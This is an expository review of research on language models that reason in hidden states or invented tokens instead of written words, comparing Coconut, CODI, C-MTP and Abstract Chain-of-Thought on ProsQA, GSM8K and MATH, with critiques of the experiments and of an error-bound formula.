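Neither study shows that a model can solve longer problems without words. Finding an opposite takes a single pass through the layers, while harder problems usually require a chain of thought. Rothschild thinks language is a useful medium for thought, and he takes the success of models that reason at length in text as support for this view. However, written steps might help for reasons unrelated to language, such as giving the model more time to compute or a place to store results.

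### Feeding the hidden state back

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", a method that removes the words but keeps the extra steps. Hao and colleagues cite much of the same brain research as Riley but take it as a reason to let models reason without words.

Coconut works as follows:

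1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the silent reasoning.
2. It passes through its layers and computes a final hidden state. An ordinary model would now choose a token and use that token's list of numbers as its next input.
3. Coconut skips this choice and uses the hidden state itself as the next input.
4. After a fixed number of these steps, another marker switches the model back to words, and it writes its answer.

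Choosing a token discards a lot of detail. GPT-2, the small 2019 model used in these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each choice carries less than 16 bits. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, though much of this may not be useful.

A model has to learn to use its own hidden states in this way. Hao and colleagues first trained the model as usual on questions, written steps and answers. They then replaced the first written step with one or more silent steps, later the first two, and so on. At each stage, they trained the model to predict the remaining written steps and the answer, so the silent steps had to help with that prediction but didn't have to reproduce the deleted text.

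Hao and colleagues also created ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up categories. One puzzle gives 38 statements, including that Fae is a tumpus, and asks whether Fae is a gwompus or a bompus. Every tumpus is also a worpus, a boompus, a jompus and a wumpus. Only the worpus leads to the answer, since every worpus is a shumpus and every shumpus is a gwompus. A model that starts by writing "Fae is a boompus" has made a true statement, but it can't reach the answer from there.

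The table compares GPT-2's scores on ProsQA with its scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Method | Arithmetic | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No intermediate steps | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without gradual replacement | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On arithmetic, Coconut improved on answering immediately by two-thirds as much as written steps did. On ProsQA, written steps made almost no difference, while Coconut raised the score by 20 points. Both gains disappeared when the researchers skipped the training that gradually replaced written steps. Coconut could therefore work without words in its intermediate steps, but it had learned to do so from reasoning written in words.

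### Why choosing a token might help

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) offers one explanation for both results. When a model writes "37", it passes on exactly 37, whether it was 99% or 60% sure of the number. Choosing a token therefore removes small errors. Hidden states have no such correction, so small errors can build up until the arithmetic goes wrong.

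But a hidden state can keep several options open. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes a related method, Soft Thinking, in which each silent step is a mixture of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "worpus" 60% and "boompus" 40%, its next input is a 60–40 blend of the two. A model that writes its steps has to choose one and may choose the wrong one. Zou and colleagues argue that this is why Coconut does better on ProsQA.

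They calculate the expected size of the error after M silent steps as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert E_M\rVert^2\right] = \frac{1-L^{2M}}{1-L^2}\, d\sigma^2$$

E is the difference between the model's hidden state and the one it would have reached without errors. The hidden state has d numbers, and each step adds a random error with variance σ² to each of them. L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two hidden states. After six steps, the squared error is 1.33 times that of a single step if L is 0.5, and 1,365 times if L is 2. The formula doesn't apply when L is 1, but the squared error is then six times that of a single step.

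The equals sign in the formula should be "at most", because the proof gives only an upper limit on the error. If L is below 1, that limit levels off instead of growing forever. Zou and colleagues don't report measuring L. In another proof, which shows that Coconut keeps several options available, they assume that its hidden states stabilize as reasoning continues. If the states approach a single point, later steps would tend to shrink errors rather than magnify them.

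The calculation also assumes that each hidden state depends only on the one before. A real model can look back at the question at every step, which gives it a chance to correct errors. Writing out the reasoning doesn't remove every small error either, because the model also looks back at hidden states from earlier tokens, and choosing a token doesn't erase the errors in those. The guarantee that written reasoning stays correct is true by definition, since it covers only errors too small to change any token. If an error is large enough to make the model write "38" instead of "37", the mistake remains in the text.

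Zou and colleagues tested their explanation by adding random noise to both kinds of model. The accuracy of written reasoning stayed level until the noise reached a threshold, then fell sharply. Coconut's accuracy began falling at once, and fell faster on arithmetic than on ProsQA. These results fit the explanation, but for written reasoning the researchers added the noise just before the model chose a token, when that choice can remove it. The experiment shows how the models respond to added noise, but not whether such errors caused Coconut's lower arithmetic score.

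They have little direct evidence that Coconut represents several possible next steps at once. They found that the probability of the most likely token at each silent step stayed below 0.6 on ProsQA, but the published measurements come from a single puzzle. The probability was between 0.2 and 0.5 on an arithmetic problem, so a low probability is not a sign of successful reasoning.

### Do the silent steps do the work?

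Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether the silent steps matter by removing them from trained models. They also trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but gave it fixed placeholders instead of feeding its hidden states back. A third model, CODI, is trained to answer correctly and to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026).

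| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Placeholders | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Written steps | 79.0% | not tested | 41.9% | not tested |

The placeholder model did nearly as well as Coconut on ProsQA, the task where silent steps had seemed to help Coconut most, without feeding anything back. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the gradual training, which used written steps, and not from searching several paths in hidden states. The probability of the correct path even rose from one silent step to the next in the placeholder model, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of such a search.

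On arithmetic, the silent steps did matter. Without them, Coconut's score fell to less than half of what GPT-2 gets when trained to answer immediately. But a model might do worse simply because it was trained with those steps, so Aswal and colleagues also tested replacing their contents. They gave a model one problem but inserted the hidden states it had computed during its silent steps on another. On arithmetic, this strongly shifted Coconut's and CODI's answers toward the other problem's answer. On ProsQA, it had almost no effect.

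Even placeholders can help, because each extra position gives the model another round of computation. Hao and colleagues describe work by Pfau and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote rows of dots, mainly on problems with parts they could work on in parallel. But Coconut beat the placeholder model by nine points on arithmetic, so passing results from one step to the next seems to help as well.

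The results also weaken part of Zou and colleagues' theory. They argue that a model can't learn to reason silently unless training replaces the written steps gradually. CODI's training doesn't replace them gradually, yet CODI did better than Coconut on arithmetic. CODI learned from a model that wrote its steps, so some guidance from written reasoning may still matter. But such guidance is not always necessary. The small recursive solvers for Sudoku and grid puzzles learned to improve hidden states using only correct answers, though each works on a narrow type of problem.

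### Longer reasoning

*Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) tests whether silent reasoning still works when it replaces longer written reasoning. It uses two models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, about ten times as many as GPT-2. The table shows results for the smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B. The lengths are averages for the written reasoning at test time.

| Written reasoning being replaced | Length in tokens | Written accuracy | Best silent accuracy | Silent as a share of written |
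|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare equations for grade-school problems | 27 | 61.9% | 54.0% | 87% |
| Sentences for grade-school problems | 70 | 53.7% | 47.8% | 89% |
| Full explanations for grade-school problems | 174 | 44.0% | 35.2% | 80% |
| Full explanations for harder problems | 350 | 23.8% | 9.9% | 42% |

The harder problems are from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. On these, the 1.5-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 14.5% with silent reasoning and about 53% with written reasoning, an even larger relative gap. The last row of the table combines longer reasoning with harder problems, so the results don't show how much of the fall is due to length. The first three rows suggest that length alone has a smaller effect.

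Even short silent reasoning may also depend on having seen similar problems in training. More than half of the 385,000 training examples for the first row follow one of 100 patterns. When Yerram and colleagues left some patterns out of training, CODI solved only 14% of the four-step problems that used them.

Their own method, C-MTP, helps explain what goes wrong. At each silent step, the model predicts two or more tokens and averages their lists of numbers to form its next input. When the researchers supplied the correct averages for every step, the model was nearly as accurate as one that had the full text. The averages therefore contained almost everything the model needed, but it often made mistakes when it had to produce them itself. Most of these mistakes were in mathematical expressions, where one wrong digit makes everything after it wrong. Increasing the compression lowered accuracy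 much less on everyday questions with little arithmetic.

C-MTP's mistakes fit Zou and colleagues' view that accumulated errors hurt performance most on tasks that require precision. But C-MTP chooses ordinary tokens before averaging them, so choosing from a fixed vocabulary is not enough to stop mistakes from spreading.

These results apply to small models that learned by imitating examples. Larger models, or ones trained by rewarding correct answers, might do better. Even where silent reasoning works as well, developers have a reason to keep written reasoning. Aswal and colleagues point out that people can check written steps for signs of harmful behavior, although the steps may not show how the model reached its answer.

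### Symbols that are not words

Written reasoning uses words and discrete symbols, while Coconut's reasoning uses neither. Equations are made of discrete symbols but not words, and they worked better than sentences in Yerram and colleagues' experiments. Llama solved 61.9% of the grade-school problems when it wrote bare equations and 53.7% when it wrote sentences, which were more than twice as long. GPT-6 Astra's notes from the ARC-AGI-3 games also relied heavily on compact notation. However, people invented equations, and language models have seen millions of them in training.

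In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) added 64 new tokens with no previous meaning to existing language models and trained the models to write up to 128 of them before answering. They call this Abstract Chain-of-Thought. A sequence of 128 tokens can carry at most 768 bits, the same as 96 characters of text at eight bits each.

The training had three parts:

1. **Learning from written reasoning.** The model received a question, a written solution, a string of new tokens and an answer. While predicting the answer, it could look back at the question and the new tokens but not at the written solution. Anything useful in the solution had to reach the answer through the new tokens, which were random at first.
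2. **Working without the solution.** The model produced its own strings from the question alone and trained on them together with the correct answers. The researchers went through these first two parts three times.
3. **Learning from rewards.** Another language model scored the answers, and training made strings that led to better answers more likely.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on 500 problems from MATH. The token counts cover both the reasoning and the answer.

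| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, written steps | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Written steps, after training with rewards | 92.6% | 1,671 |
| New tokens, after all three parts | 90.8% | 144 |
| New tokens, rewards only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Written steps gradually removed | 88.6% | 169 |

With the new tokens, the model scored within two points of written reasoning and used less than a tenth as many tokens. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, it did slightly better, scoring 58.8 compared with 58.1. This is good evidence that a language model can do without most of the words it normally writes while reasoning. As with Coconut, the model first had to learn from written solutions. When trained with rewards alone, it did no better than the original model.

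It is less clear how much the new tokens contribute. The model in the last row of the table gradually lost its written steps and received nothing in their place. It solved 88.6% of the problems, compared with 88.0% for the model with the new tokens before training with rewards. Ramji and colleagues don't report how much that training would have improved the model without intermediate steps, so the new tokens' advantage may be due to the rewards.

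In a separate test, scrambling the order of the new tokens reduced accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. This is better evidence that the tokens matter, since the model was evidently using their order. The model also came to use a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words. Ramji and colleagues see this as a sign of a learned "reasoning language", but processes that have nothing to do with meaning can produce the same pattern.

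On problems from the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, the version with new tokens scored 24.4%, nearly as high as the 25.6% for written reasoning. But it produced an average of 3,438 tokens, and at most 128 of them could be new ones. The rest was ordinary text that counts as the model's answer, and the model probably did much of its reasoning there. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can solve the hardest problems tested without written steps.

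The new tokens nearly matched written reasoning on problems from MATH, while methods like CODI fell far behind, but discreteness may not explain the difference. Ramji and colleagues used a model at least five times as large as Yerram and colleagues' and also trained it with rewards, and they didn't test Coconut or CODI on it. To separate the effect of discreteness from the effect of words, someone would have to train the same model, on the same problems and with the same rewards, to reason in English, in equations, in new tokens and in hidden states.
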